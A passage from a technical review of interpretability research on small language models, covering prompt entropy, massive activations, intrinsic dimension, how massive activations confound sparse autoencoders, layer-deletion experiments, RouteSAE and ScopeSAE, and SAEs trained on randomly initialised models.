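| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 each | 4 × 0.347 = 1.386 | 4 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.97 and three of 0.01 | 0.030 + 3 × 0.046 = 0.168 | 1.2 |

Skean and colleagues call the result prompt entropy when the rows of Z are the tokens of one text. In Pythia-410M, it dropped steeply in the middle layers and then recovered. It stayed high throughout BERT-base and changed little with depth in Mamba-370M. Among Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, larger models had deeper dips. The middle layers also changed most during training, and their entropy fell steadily.

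Skean and colleagues concluded that the middle layers compress the text, discarding noise and keeping the information that matters for meaning. But in their own results, BERT and Mamba also had their best embeddings in intermediate layers, without a comparable dip, so the dip cannot be necessary for good embeddings. Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to training on next-token prediction, but Mamba is trained that way too.

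The correlations they report are also weaker support than they look. Entropy and several other measures tracked task performance closely across the layers of Pythia-410M, but there are only 24 layers, and any two quantities that change smoothly with depth are likely to correlate. Some of the correlations run in an unexpected direction. The measures LiDAR and DiME are higher when a text's representation stays recognisable despite added typing errors. If good layers filter out noise, these scores should be high where embeddings are best, but in Pythia-410M they were low there.

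### Massive activations and attention sinks

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced the dip to a few tokens whose residual-stream vectors are far longer than the rest. Many transformers produce such vectors, in which some individual values, called massive activations, are thousands of times the typical size. Massive activations occur most often on the first token of a text and hardly depend on what the text says.

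The same tokens usually act as attention sinks, meaning many attention heads put much of their weight on them even though these tokens carry little information. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it cannot give every token zero weight. Putting most of the weight on a token whose contribution is close to zero has nearly the same effect.

A single massive activation can make the entropy very low. In a text of 20 tokens whose activations are all perpendicular and of length 1, the 20 shares are equal and the entropy is log 20, or 3.0. If the first activation becomes 100 times as long and the other 19 are unchanged, its squared length is 10,000, its share is 10,000/10,019, and the entropy falls to 0.02. By this measure the text has been compressed almost to a single direction, even though the other 19 tokens are as distinct as before.

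Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved a general version. Let c be the squared length of the first activation divided by the combined squared lengths of the others, and let a, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others line up with it. Then the largest share satisfies

p₁ ≥ (c + a) / (c + 1)

In the example, c is about 526 and a is 0, so the bound is 0.998, which matches the actual share. In Pythia-410M, the bound was loose in the early layers and nearly exact in the middle layers, where the first token's activation was by far the longest.

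The team checked the timing in six models, two of them small (Pythia-410M and Bloom 1.7B). In each model, the first token's activation grew sharply at the same layer whatever the input, which was layer 5 of 24 in Pythia-410M. Entropy dropped and attention sinks appeared at about the same depth. From one layer to the next, changes in the norm of the first token's activation had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the share of heads using that token as a sink.

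An intervention supports a causal link between the massive activation and the entropy dip. When the team deleted what the first MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In Pythia-410M, the massive activation builds up in stages, and the dip disappeared completely only after the team deleted the MLP contributions at layer 0 and layers 5 to 7. The link to attention sinks is less consistent, since in some models the sinks remained without the entropy dip.

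This explanation also fits Mamba's flat curve, because a model without attention does not need attention sinks. It might also explain a finding in a 2024 paper by Skean and colleagues, where prompts from a medical chatbot fell into two groups, one with high and one with low entropy, in the middle layers of transformers. Prompt length, complexity and overlap with the training data did not explain the split. Massive activations can also occur on punctuation and other delimiters, so the two groups may differ in which tokens have them, but this is a guess.

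Massive activations appear early in training. In Pythia-410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw them emerge at about step 1,000 of 143,000, together with the entropy dip and the sinks. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) tracks massive activations through the training of Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including Pythia-1B. In early and late layers, they grew quickly during the first 60,000 steps and then gradually declined.

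The entropy dip is therefore weak evidence that middle layers discard noise. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still argue that compression helps with embedding tasks, as part of a three-stage account of how models use their depth. One could test this claim directly by deleting the massive activations and checking whether the middle layers lose their advantage on those tasks.

### Intrinsic dimension

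Another measurement of a layer is its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which its activations vary. A curved wire in a room occupies three dimensions, but one number is enough to specify a position along it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1.

The distances between neighbouring points provide an estimate. If points fill a d-dimensional space evenly, the number within distance r of any one of them grows as r to the power d. Doubling the number of neighbours from k to 2k therefore multiplies the distance by about 2^(1/d). That is a factor of 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and only 1.035 in 20 dimensions. Turning this round gives

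d ≈ log 2 / log(r₂ₖ / rₖ)

where rₖ is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, fitted a refined version of this rule to many points at once. They usually set k near 32, since noise distorts the estimate at very short distances and the curvature of the data distorts it at long ones.

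Their main models were OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and recorded the activation of the last token in each sequence, because only the last token can draw on the whole sequence. The estimated dimensions were in the tens, far below 4,096. In four of the models, the dimension rose from about layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT, the peak came later, at layers 17 to 23.

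Two controls suggest that the peak reflects something the models learned about language. Untrained models had no peak. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words in the text collections, which keeps word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, the dimension stayed low in every layer.

They then trained small nonlinear probes on each layer. Probes for sentence length and for whether a particular word had appeared became less accurate as the dimension rose. Probes for detecting two swapped words, a word that made no sense in its sentence, or two clauses in the wrong order reached or came close to their best accuracy within the peak. So did linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments. The peak thus marks where this information first becomes easy to read. Accuracy on these syntactic, semantic and classification tasks mostly stayed high in later layers.

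Models that predicted text better tended to have earlier peaks, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between prediction error and the layer where the peak began. That figure comes from 15 combinations of model and text collection, but these cover only five models, so it is suggestive at most.

There is less evidence for smaller models. In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues repeated the main measurements on Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-12B, using only Wikipedia text. The profile had a similar shape in both models, with a lower peak in the smaller one, and the syntactic and semantic probes again levelled off within the peak. Pythia-2.8B is near the upper limit of what counts as a small model in this report.

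Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*. They gave the models 17-word sentences built from a fixed pattern with 12 free word choices. In some versions they tied neighbouring words together, which left six, four or three free choices. Averaged over layers, intrinsic dimension was roughly the same in wide and narrow models. It changed abruptly in the 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models about 1,000 steps into training, which is also when scores on language tasks began to rise.

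### Why entropy falls while dimension rises

In the middle layers, prompt entropy falls, which Skean and colleagues describe as a bottleneck, and intrinsic dimension rises, which Cheng and colleagues describe as an expansion. Both descriptions can be right, because prompt entropy and intrinsic dimension are different properties.

| | Prompt entropy | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Points measured | All tokens of one text | Last token of each of thousands of texts |
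| Quantity used | Squared length along each direction | Distances between close neighbours |
| First token of the text | Included | Left out |
| Main cause of the mid-layer change | A massive activation, usually on the first token | Differences between texts that the model has learned to represent |

A massive activation on the first token lowers prompt entropy almost to zero, but a sample of last tokens doesn't include it. Intrinsic dimension can rise at the same time, because the last tokens of different texts can spread out in more ways than before.

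Entropy and intrinsic dimension can differ even on the same points, because entropy is based on straight directions and intrinsic dimension allows for curves. Lee and colleagues compared intrinsic dimension with linear dimension, the number of principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them) needed to capture 99% of the variance. Linear dimension grew in proportion to the width of the residual stream, reaching hundreds or thousands in the larger models. It mainly reflected superficial variety in the wording, whereas by the end of training intrinsic dimension reflected how many meaningful combinations the sentences contained.

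A layer with an intrinsic dimension of 20 can have many more than 20 features. If a layer represents 16,000 features as directions and any one text activates 20 of them, only the strengths of those 20 can vary close to that text's activation, so the local dimension is about 20. An intrinsic dimension in the tens is therefore compatible with the large dictionaries that SAEs learn, and it cannot be used to estimate how large a dictionary should be.

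### What massive activations do to sparse autoencoders

When SAEs are trained on intermediate layers, a few tokens with massive activations can make explained variance look far too good, as in the earlier example of passages with one very long activation. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this effect in ten models, mostly with TopK SAEs that had 64 active latents. At the middle layer, the first principal component alone accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

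If w is this component's share of the variance, the unexplained part of the variance splits into

total unexplained = w × (unexplained along the component) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

SAEs reconstruct the dominant component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and

unexplained elsewhere ≈ total unexplained / (1 − w)

In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant component accounts for 96.4% of the total variance (w = 0.964), so an SAE with an explained variance of 0.99 would miss about 28% of the variation outside that component. The worst case was Qwen-2.5-7B, where SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant component.

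The second problem concerns which latents look important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much setting each one to zero worsened the model's predictions. They then retrained the SAE from different random starting weights and checked whether the top 50 latents reappeared, counting a match when two directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. The table shows their results for four small models, with the error multiplier 1/(1 − w) added.

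| Model and layer | Variance on the first component | Error multiplier | Top 50 found again, TopK | Top 50 found again, ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 of 12 | 97.0% | 33 | 5.5% | 100% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 6 of 12 | 93.4% | 15 | 9% | 96.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B, layer 12 of 24 | 96.4% | 28 | 10% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 of 26 | 78.1% | 4.6 | 80.5% | 97% |

In the five most affected models, which include the first three in the table, 47% to 63% of all latents reappeared. So the latents that seemed most important were much less reproducible than average.

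Suppose the dominant component of a two-dimensional activation points along (1, 0). An SAE can reproduce it with one latent in that direction, or with two latents, (0.5, 0.866) and (0.5, −0.866), each with value 1, because their vertical parts cancel. Under TopK, the two solutions are equally good as long as the number of active latents stays within the limit, so different starting weights lead to different sets of latents. Setting the first of the pair to zero leaves (0.5, −0.866), which has a large vertical part that the original activation lacked. This makes the model's predictions worse, so the latent looks important. The L1 penalty is 2 for the pair and 1 for the single latent, so it favours the single latent.

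Delisle and Tan confirmed the main step of this explanation. In four models, including Pythia-1.4B, they removed only the part of each top latent's contribution outside the dominant component. This did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent. JumpReLU SAEs were also unreliable in the affected models. In Pythia-1.4B, only 12% of the top 50 latents reappeared.

Results varied greatly with depth in a separate experiment on Pythia-1.4B. The first component held 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at layer 23, the last. With a standard SAE, 14% of the top latents reappeared at layer 3, 8% at layer 12 and 96% at layer 23. Layer 12, the middle layer that researchers would normally choose, had the least reproducible top latents of the three.

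The simplest precaution is to leave the affected tokens out of training. Lieberum and colleagues excluded padding and the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. In their Gemma Scope SAEs, the error outside the dominant component is 1.02 to 1.05 times the reported error. The ratio is about 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen-Scope, it is about 99 if users include the extreme activations that the Qwen team filtered out, and close to 1 if they filter them out too.

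Dropping just the first token is not always enough. In Llama-3.1-8B it cut the first component's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, because other tokens had massive activations too.

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the dominant component before training and add it back to the reconstruction. At layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, this raised the share of top latents that reappeared from 8% to 92%. Automatic interpretability scores for the top latents also rose in that model but fell in Gemma 2 2B. For an existing SAE, researchers can exclude latents that overlap with the component from the ranking. The overlapping latents were at most 4% of the live latents, and the top 50 of the remainder reappeared 77.5% to 96% of the time.

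Neither remedy solves the wider problem of reproducibility, since only 44% to 68% of latents across whole dictionaries reappeared, with or without the dominant component. The component hardly affected some uses of SAEs. When Delisle and Tan classified texts by topic, sentiment or emotion from 20 latents, removing it changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### From the best embedding layer to the best layer for features

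Researchers sometimes cite the embedding results as a reason to look for features in the middle of a model. This is partly justified, because if a probe can detect a text's topic or sentiment from a layer, an SAE trained on that layer may find it too. Cheng and colleagues' probes also suggest that the earliest layers are a poor place to look for sentence-level meaning.

Brain recordings offer some independent support. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that compared models with brain scans of people reading, listening or watching. Most fitted a linear map from a layer's activations to the scans. Middle layers usually gave the best predictions, and one study found better predictions from layers with higher intrinsic dimension. The best depth varied, from fairly early layers in LLaMA models to about three quarters of the way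 through OPT models. The reviewers judged agreement qualitatively because the studies used different data and methods. Like an embedding test, a linear map to brain activity shows only what information a layer contains.

Embedding tests miss many of the features researchers look for. They reduce each text to one vector and mostly measure broad properties such as topic, sentiment and similarity. An SAE breaks down the activation of each token, and researchers may want it to find details such as an unclosed bracket, a grammatical subject or the first letter of the next word. A layer could do poorly on embedding tasks and still have clear features for such details.

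The best layer depends on how researchers read out the answer, even for a single set of questions. On ARC Easy, a collection of multiple-choice science questions, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that a linear probe did best at 25% to 75% of the model's depth and then got worse. When they instead applied the model's own final output step to each layer, accuracy in the larger models stayed roughly flat until 40% to 60% of the depth and then rose sharply. Researchers looking for features that directly influence the model's answer therefore have reason to choose a later layer than those looking for features of the question.

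Neither a good embedding score nor a latent found at a single layer shows where the model computes a property or whether the model uses it. The differences between layers can also be small. In Pythia-410M, the best layer scored 3.5 percentage points higher than the last, which is hardly enough to rule out the later layers for every purpose.

A layer with good embeddings can be difficult for an SAE. Pythia-1.4B's middle layer has a massive-activation problem that its last layer largely lacks. The SAE results for Minerva-1B and Qwen3-1.7B did not clearly favour the middle layers either.

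A direct test would rank the layers of one model by embedding score, rank them again by how well individual latents match a varied list of known properties, and check whether the two rankings agree. Gemma 2 2B is a good candidate because it already has SAEs at all 26 layers, trained without the worst of the outlier tokens. Until someone runs this test, the middle of the network is a sensible place to start, but researchers should also train or download SAEs for an earlier and a later layer and compare them on the property they want to study.

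## Experiments that remove, swap or select layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed or reordered a language model's layers and measured how much its predictions changed, to find out whether the model needs what each layer adds.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues deleted individual layers and swapped adjacent ones throughout four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) and four Pythia models (410 million to 6.9 billion). They used a million tokens from the Pile and did no retraining. Deleting layer 8, for example, means passing the residual stream from layer 7 straight to layer 9, and swapping layers 8 and 9 means running layer 9 first.

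The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions, and changes to the first and last layers did the most damage. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model and spread its predictions thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers was about as bad in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. An earlier test in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found that only the first layer was crucial.

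*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* reports that researchers removed up to half of the layers from some open models with little loss on question-answering tests. They then retrained the models slightly, so the remaining layers may have learned to do some of what the removed layers did.

The middle layers may still be a good place to look for features. Even if removing layer 8 hardly affects a model's output, the residual stream there can contain many useful features carried over from earlier layers.

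Lad and colleagues suggest that models with more layers have more redundancy. They compared GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, with Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers and nearly as many parameters. Attention heads in the second half of GPT-2 XL were more interchangeable. The two models also differ in their training and in how they combine attention with the MLP, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers. Part of the effect may arise because each layer is a smaller share of a deeper model. One layer is 2% of the layers in GPT-2 XL, 6% in Llama-3.2-1B and 8% in GPT-2 Small.

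### Four proposed stages

From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages.

The first is detokenization, in which early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention heads in these layers put much of their weight on the last few tokens, and this preference fades with depth. In Pythia-2.8B, one head in layer 2 specialises in words that span several tokens, such as "refurbishments", and moves information from the earlier pieces to the last one.

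In the second stage, feature engineering, the model computes properties such as a word's meaning in context. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word like "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences, and accuracy peaked near the middle of each network. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. Its predictions at this depth were very uncertain, so the model had information about meaning that it had not yet turned into a prediction. When they moved an MLP one place earlier, its output resembled that of the MLP it replaced, which suggests that neighbouring layers work on the same features.

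Prediction ensembling starts around the midpoint. Predictions from the logit lens become steadily more certain and closer to the model's final predictions. "Prediction neurons", which strongly raise the scores of particular tokens, also appear from about this depth.

In the last stage, residual sharpening, the model removes unlikely candidates. "Suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons in the final layers. Running a block of five later layers twice made the final predictions more certain. Lad and colleagues renamed this stage "residual calibration" in the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*.

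The evidence is strongest for the first layer, where deletion has a clear effect. The evidence for the boundary between the second and third stages relies more on correlations. The word-meaning probes were also weak, peaking at just over 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The overall pattern appears in small models too. Across 16 models, including GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint and MLP outputs were largest near the end. But Lad and colleagues did not measure whether the stages are as distinct in the smallest models, and most of the models they use as main examples of the second stage have 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. GPT-2 Small averages only three layers per stage, and the researchers say that several stages can overlap within one layer, so the boundaries in such a model may be too blurred to help in choosing a layer.

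### Following features through the layers

The stages are averages, and Lad and colleagues note that individual tokens may be processed differently. This is a problem for an SAE trained only at layer 8. The model may finish a common phrase using information from the early layers, but need much later ones to compare two clauses. A feature may also persist through layers 5 to 11 and be counted again in each layer's dictionary. If several layers each contribute part of a feature, as may happen, no single layer's dictionary would show how it developed.

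In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) studied how features persist across layers. They trained a single SAE on residual stream activations from all layers, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. Each latent has the same direction at every layer, so researchers can follow it through the network. The models included Pythia from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Most training runs took 12 to 24 hours on one RTX 3090.

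Lawson and colleagues found that, for any one token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and the layer could differ between tokens. They had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream is a running sum.

They measured this by treating a latent's activation as a distribution over layer numbers. They calculated its variance for single tokens and then for all tokens pooled. Two invented latents, each active on two tokens, show the difference:

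| | Token A | Token B | Average variance for one token | Pooled variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent latent | Equally at layers 3 to 9 | Equally at layers 3 to 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Latent that changes layer | Layer 3 only | Layer 9 only | 0 | 9 |

The single-token variance is 100% of the pooled variance for a persistent latent, and 0% for a latent that activates at only one layer for each token but at different layers for different tokens. Lawson and colleagues measured roughly 1% to 10%, which is much closer to the second case.

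A feature may persist in later layers even if its latent is active at only one layer. The SAE allowed only 32 active latents per activation, so a latent could switch off because others had become stronger, even though its feature was still present. Later layers might also represent the same feature in a different direction, and so need a different latent for it. Lawson and colleagues found few latents with nearly the same direction, but that check would miss a feature whose direction had changed substantially. When they translated each layer's activations into the final layer's coordinates before encoding them, latent activity for a single token spread over more layers, but the overall result was similar.

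The SAEs also varied in quality. Their reconstructions raised the loss by 0.40 in Pythia-1B and by 1.48 in Gemma 2 2B, so the Gemma result deserves less weight.

### RouteSAE and the choice of one layer per token

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces RouteSAE, which selects one layer per token, whereas multi-layer SAEs process every layer for every token. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small router adds up the token's activations from layers 3 to 11 and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix to score each of the nine layers. It converts the scores to probabilities and picks the most probable layer. That layer's activation, multiplied by the layer's probability, goes into a shared TopK SAE with 16,384 latents. The router and the SAE train together to minimise reconstruction error.

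With 64 active latents, RouteSAE produced 22.5% more interpretable latents than the baseline SAE, and GPT-4o rated a sample of them 22.3% higher. A latent counted as interpretable if its activation exceeded 15 in at least four contexts. This threshold measures how strongly and how often a latent fires, which is weak evidence about its meaning.

A control with random routing sometimes produced more of these latents than RouteSAE, and its latents were rated higher than those of a TopK SAE at layer 11. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from mixing layers, regardless of what the router had learned.

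In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) later trained RouteSAE on the same model and layers and got a different result. Their router chose layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens, whereas the original paper shows the highest weights at both the shallow and deep ends of the range. They also found fewer interpretable latents with RouteSAE (2,784) than with a TopK SAE at layer 11 (2,916), so they did not reproduce RouteSAE's advantage. They argue that a router trained on reconstruction error will favour whichever layer is easiest to reconstruct, which is plausible but does not explain why the original router behaved differently.

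RouteSAE also reads only one layer for each token. Its developers acknowledge that it is not yet well suited to finding features spread across several layers.

### How ScopeSAE selects a layer

ScopeSAE, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, selects the layer according to its influence on the prediction. Let J be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true next token. A backward pass through the model calculates the gradient gₗ, which describes how J responds to small changes in the activation hₗ at layer l. The layer's score is the dot product

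sₗ = gₗ · hₗ

For example, if hₗ = (2, 1) and gₗ = (0.3, −0.1), the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The score is a first-order estimate of how much setting hₗ to zero would lower J. ScopeSAE picks the highest-scoring layer from layers 3 to 11 and replaces its activation with a reconstruction from a shared TopK SAE.

Zeng and colleagues standardise the nine scores for each token so that differences in gradient size do not bias the choice of layer. This step cannot affect the choice, because subtracting the same mean from all nine scores and dividing by the same standard deviation leaves their order unchanged.

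The score is also a poor estimate of the effect of actually setting an activation to zero. In that test, layer 3 was the most important for every token, but the gradient score ranked layer 3 first for only 15.4% of tokens, layer 11 for 17.8%, and each layer in between for 8% to 12%. Zeng and colleagues respond that zeroing an early layer mostly measures the damage to everything after it. When they removed only what each layer had added, the top-ranked layers were again spread over all nine. Which layer is most relevant therefore depends heavily on the definition of relevance.

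The results below compare ScopeSAE with a TopK SAE at layer 11, using 64 active latents. KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities move from the original model's.

| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | ScopeSAE, layers 3 to 11 | TopK SAE, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss increase | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| KL divergence | 495 | 109 |
| Interpretable latents | 5,319 | 2,916 |
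| Average GPT-4o rating, out of 5 | 4.44 | 4.15 |

Surprisingly, the model predicted text better with ScopeSAE's reconstructions than with its own activations, even though those reconstructions were less accurate than the TopK SAE's. The loss changed by −0.20, which means that the probability of the true next token rose by about 22% on average (as a geometric mean). Lawson and colleagues had already recorded a change of −0.08 for one of their SAEs on Pythia-160M, although Zeng and colleagues believed that nobody had reported such an effect for SAEs before.

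### Is the reconstruction better than the original?

ScopeSAE uses the true next token to select the layer, so the selection can leak information about the answer. Suppose that reconstructing either of two layers raises or lowers J by 0.3 at random. Neither reconstruction helps on average, but using the answer to pick the better layer each time gains 0.15 on average. A choice among nine layers can carry up to log 9, or about 2.2, nats of information. The loss is also measured in nats, and its improvement was only 0.20.

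Zeng and colleagues reply that the activation comes from an ordinary run of the model and depends only on the preceding text. That is true, but the choice of layer still carries information about the true next token. Their better evidence comes from retraining ScopeSAE and selecting layers using the model's own top prediction instead of the true token. Over three training runs, the average loss change was −0.206, compared with −0.197 in the original version. ScopeSAE therefore does not need the true next token to lower the loss.

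Another control kept the original selection rule, including its use of the true token, but trained a separate TopK SAE for each layer. The loss rose by 0.081, so the improvement depended on training one SAE on the selected activations as well as on selecting the layer.

The improvement depends on whether the model was already right:

| Model's original top prediction | Selected with the true token | Selected with the predicted token |
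|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.438 | −0.469 |
| Incorrect | +0.144 | +0.167 |

ScopeSAE seems to make the model more confident in its existing first choice. This lowers the average loss if the first choice is right often enough, and the figures imply that it was right for about 59% of tokens. Using the predicted token to select the layer also requires running the whole model first, so information from the last layers influences what happens in the earlier ones.

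Zeng and colleagues attribute the effect to what the SAE leaves out. The part of the reconstruction error perpendicular to the gradient appears to act as noise, since adding it back raised the loss by 0.33. When they trained the decoder further to keep the model's output close to the original, the loss change went from −0.20 to +0.07. They take this as evidence that the choice of activations caused the improvement. However, keeping the output close to the original would tend to remove an improvement whatever its cause.

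A simpler control would be to sharpen the original model's output probabilities by a fixed amount, chosen on separate text, and see whether the loss falls as much. Zeng and colleagues do not report this comparison.

The unmodified model's loss also needs checking. In one test, the loss was 3.78 with ScopeSAE's reconstructions, which implies about 3.98 without them. If the same model ranked the true token first 59% of the time, its loss on the other tokens would have to average roughly 8 to 9, or a probability of one in several thousand for the true token. The loss and the 59% figure may come from different samples of text. But in Qwen2.5-0.5B the loss reportedly fell by 1.15, which would more than triple the average probability of the true token. Improvements this large could mean that something in the setup impaired the original models and ScopeSAE partly repaired the damage.

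ScopeSAE's latents may still be useful even if this result has an ordinary explanation. Most of them are tied to one depth. Of 100 latents that Zeng and colleagues examined, 87 had all their strongest examples at a single selected layer. In the multi-layer SAEs, a latent often appeared at different layers for different tokens. This comparison is limited because ScopeSAE takes only the selected layer as input and the check covered only the strongest examples. The depths were also unexpected. A latent for comparison words such as "than" always came from layer 3, while RouteSAE's developers placed a similar feature, "more [X] than [Y]", in the deeper layers.

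### Choosing a layer in a 16-layer or 26-layer model

Zeng and colleagues trained control SAEs in the same way at each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so their results are useful for comparing layers. From layer 3 to layer 11, the loss increase ranged only from 0.070 to 0.126, and the number of interpretable latents from 2,837 to 3,135. The loss increase then grew, reaching 0.389 at layer 15. In Qwen3-1.7B, reconstructions preserved predictions better towards the end, so the decline in later layers may not apply to other model families.

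These general measures give little reason to prefer one layer between 3 and 11 over another. The property under study is a better basis for the choice. The table lists starting points for Llama-3.2-1B and two 26-layer Gemma models. For the Gemma models, it includes only layers with a larger selection of SAEs.

| Property of interest | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms and short phrases | 3 or 4 | 5 | 7 |
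| Meaning in context | 7 or 8 | 12 | 13 |
| Information that shapes the next token | 11 | 19 | 17 |

The Gemma columns extrapolate from relative depth because neither Lad and colleagues' experiments nor ScopeSAE's included a 26-layer model. If deeper networks spread similar work over more layers, moving one layer up or down should matter less in a 26-layer model than in a 16-layer one.

When researchers find a promising latent, they should measure activations along its direction in the neighbouring layers on the same texts. If the signal first appears at layer 6 and remains until layer 11, they should look in layer 6 for the computation that produced it. Removing layer 6's attention and MLP outputs separately would then show which of them the signal depends on.

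## Comparisons with random models and random features

A latent that fires on legal language may reflect something the model learned. It may also reflect the words that legal documents repeat, or the SAE's training method, which will find some directions in almost any data. To separate these explanations, researchers train the same kind of SAE on an untrained model, or freeze part of the SAE during training, and check which results still hold.

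### Models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model.

| Version | What the SAE is trained on |
|---|---|
| Trained | The ordinary model |
| Step 0 | The model's published starting weights, before any training |
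| Randomised, including embeddings | Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix |
| Randomised, keeping embeddings | The same, except that the input and output token tables stay as trained |
| Noise control | The trained model, with a fresh random vector in place of each token |

In the noise control, the same word has a different vector every time it occurs, so a latent has nothing consistent to detect.

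The SAEs used TopK with 32 active latents and were 64 times as wide as the residual stream, which gives 131,072 latents for Pythia-1B. The team trained each SAE on 100 million tokens, covering every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B. They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage had activated the latent. These judgments were scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

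In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The scores also did not separate trained from randomised weights in Pythia-410M. The gap was clearer in the smallest models, where latents from random weights scored relatively low. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of learning in a model with about a billion parameters than in one with 70 million.

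Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and randomised models. Loss increase is not a useful comparison, because a random model predicts text so badly that the effect of replacing its activations means little. The team also trained SAEs on a billion tokens for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M and got similar results. For Pythia-1B, they trained deliberately poor SAEs, only twice as wide as the residual stream and with four active latents. Reconstruction was clearly worse, but the interpretability scores hardly changed.

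These are averages over 100 latents, less than 0.1% of the dictionary for Pythia-1B. A minority of latents could be specific to the trained model without noticeably changing the average. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

A random network can have interpretable latents because text is already sparse: any one word is absent from most passages. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero feature strengths and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

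Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the sparse list z is the same, and an SAE can still recover it. Toy experiments suggested that random MLPs preserve this structure and may make their inputs sparser. The team did not determine which of these two effects matters more in full transformers.

### Latents tied to a single token

One measurement did separate trained models from random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most strongly, calculated the share of its total activation that fell on each token, and computed the Shannon entropy of these shares. A latent that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among ten different tokens has an entropy of log 10, or 2.3. In trained models, average entropy rose with depth, so latents became less tied to single tokens. In randomised models, it was generally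 lower and did not rise in this way.

A single-token latent misses the context in which its token appears. For example, one at layer 12 of Pythia-6.9B at step 0 fired on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaching, medical simulators and running shoes. By contrast, a latent at layer 8 of the trained model fired on both "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

This affects which intermediate-layer latents count as evidence of learning. A latent at layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B that fires on one word is weak evidence, because a random 16-layer network would probably also preserve that word's identity up to layer 8. A latent that fires on many different words, and whose explanation predicts when it fires, is much stronger evidence. Both conditions matter because latents in the noise control also had high entropy, but no explanation predicted when they fired. In Pythia-6.9B,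 latents with both high entropy and a high explanation score were characteristic of the trained model.

The drop in single-token latents between layers 2 and 8 of Minerva-1B fits the pattern seen in trained models, but that study had no random version of the model for comparison. Single-token latents can be real features. To show that training produced one, a researcher would need further evidence, such as the latent firing on "trainers" only when the word means shoes.

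### Dictionaries with parts that cannot learn

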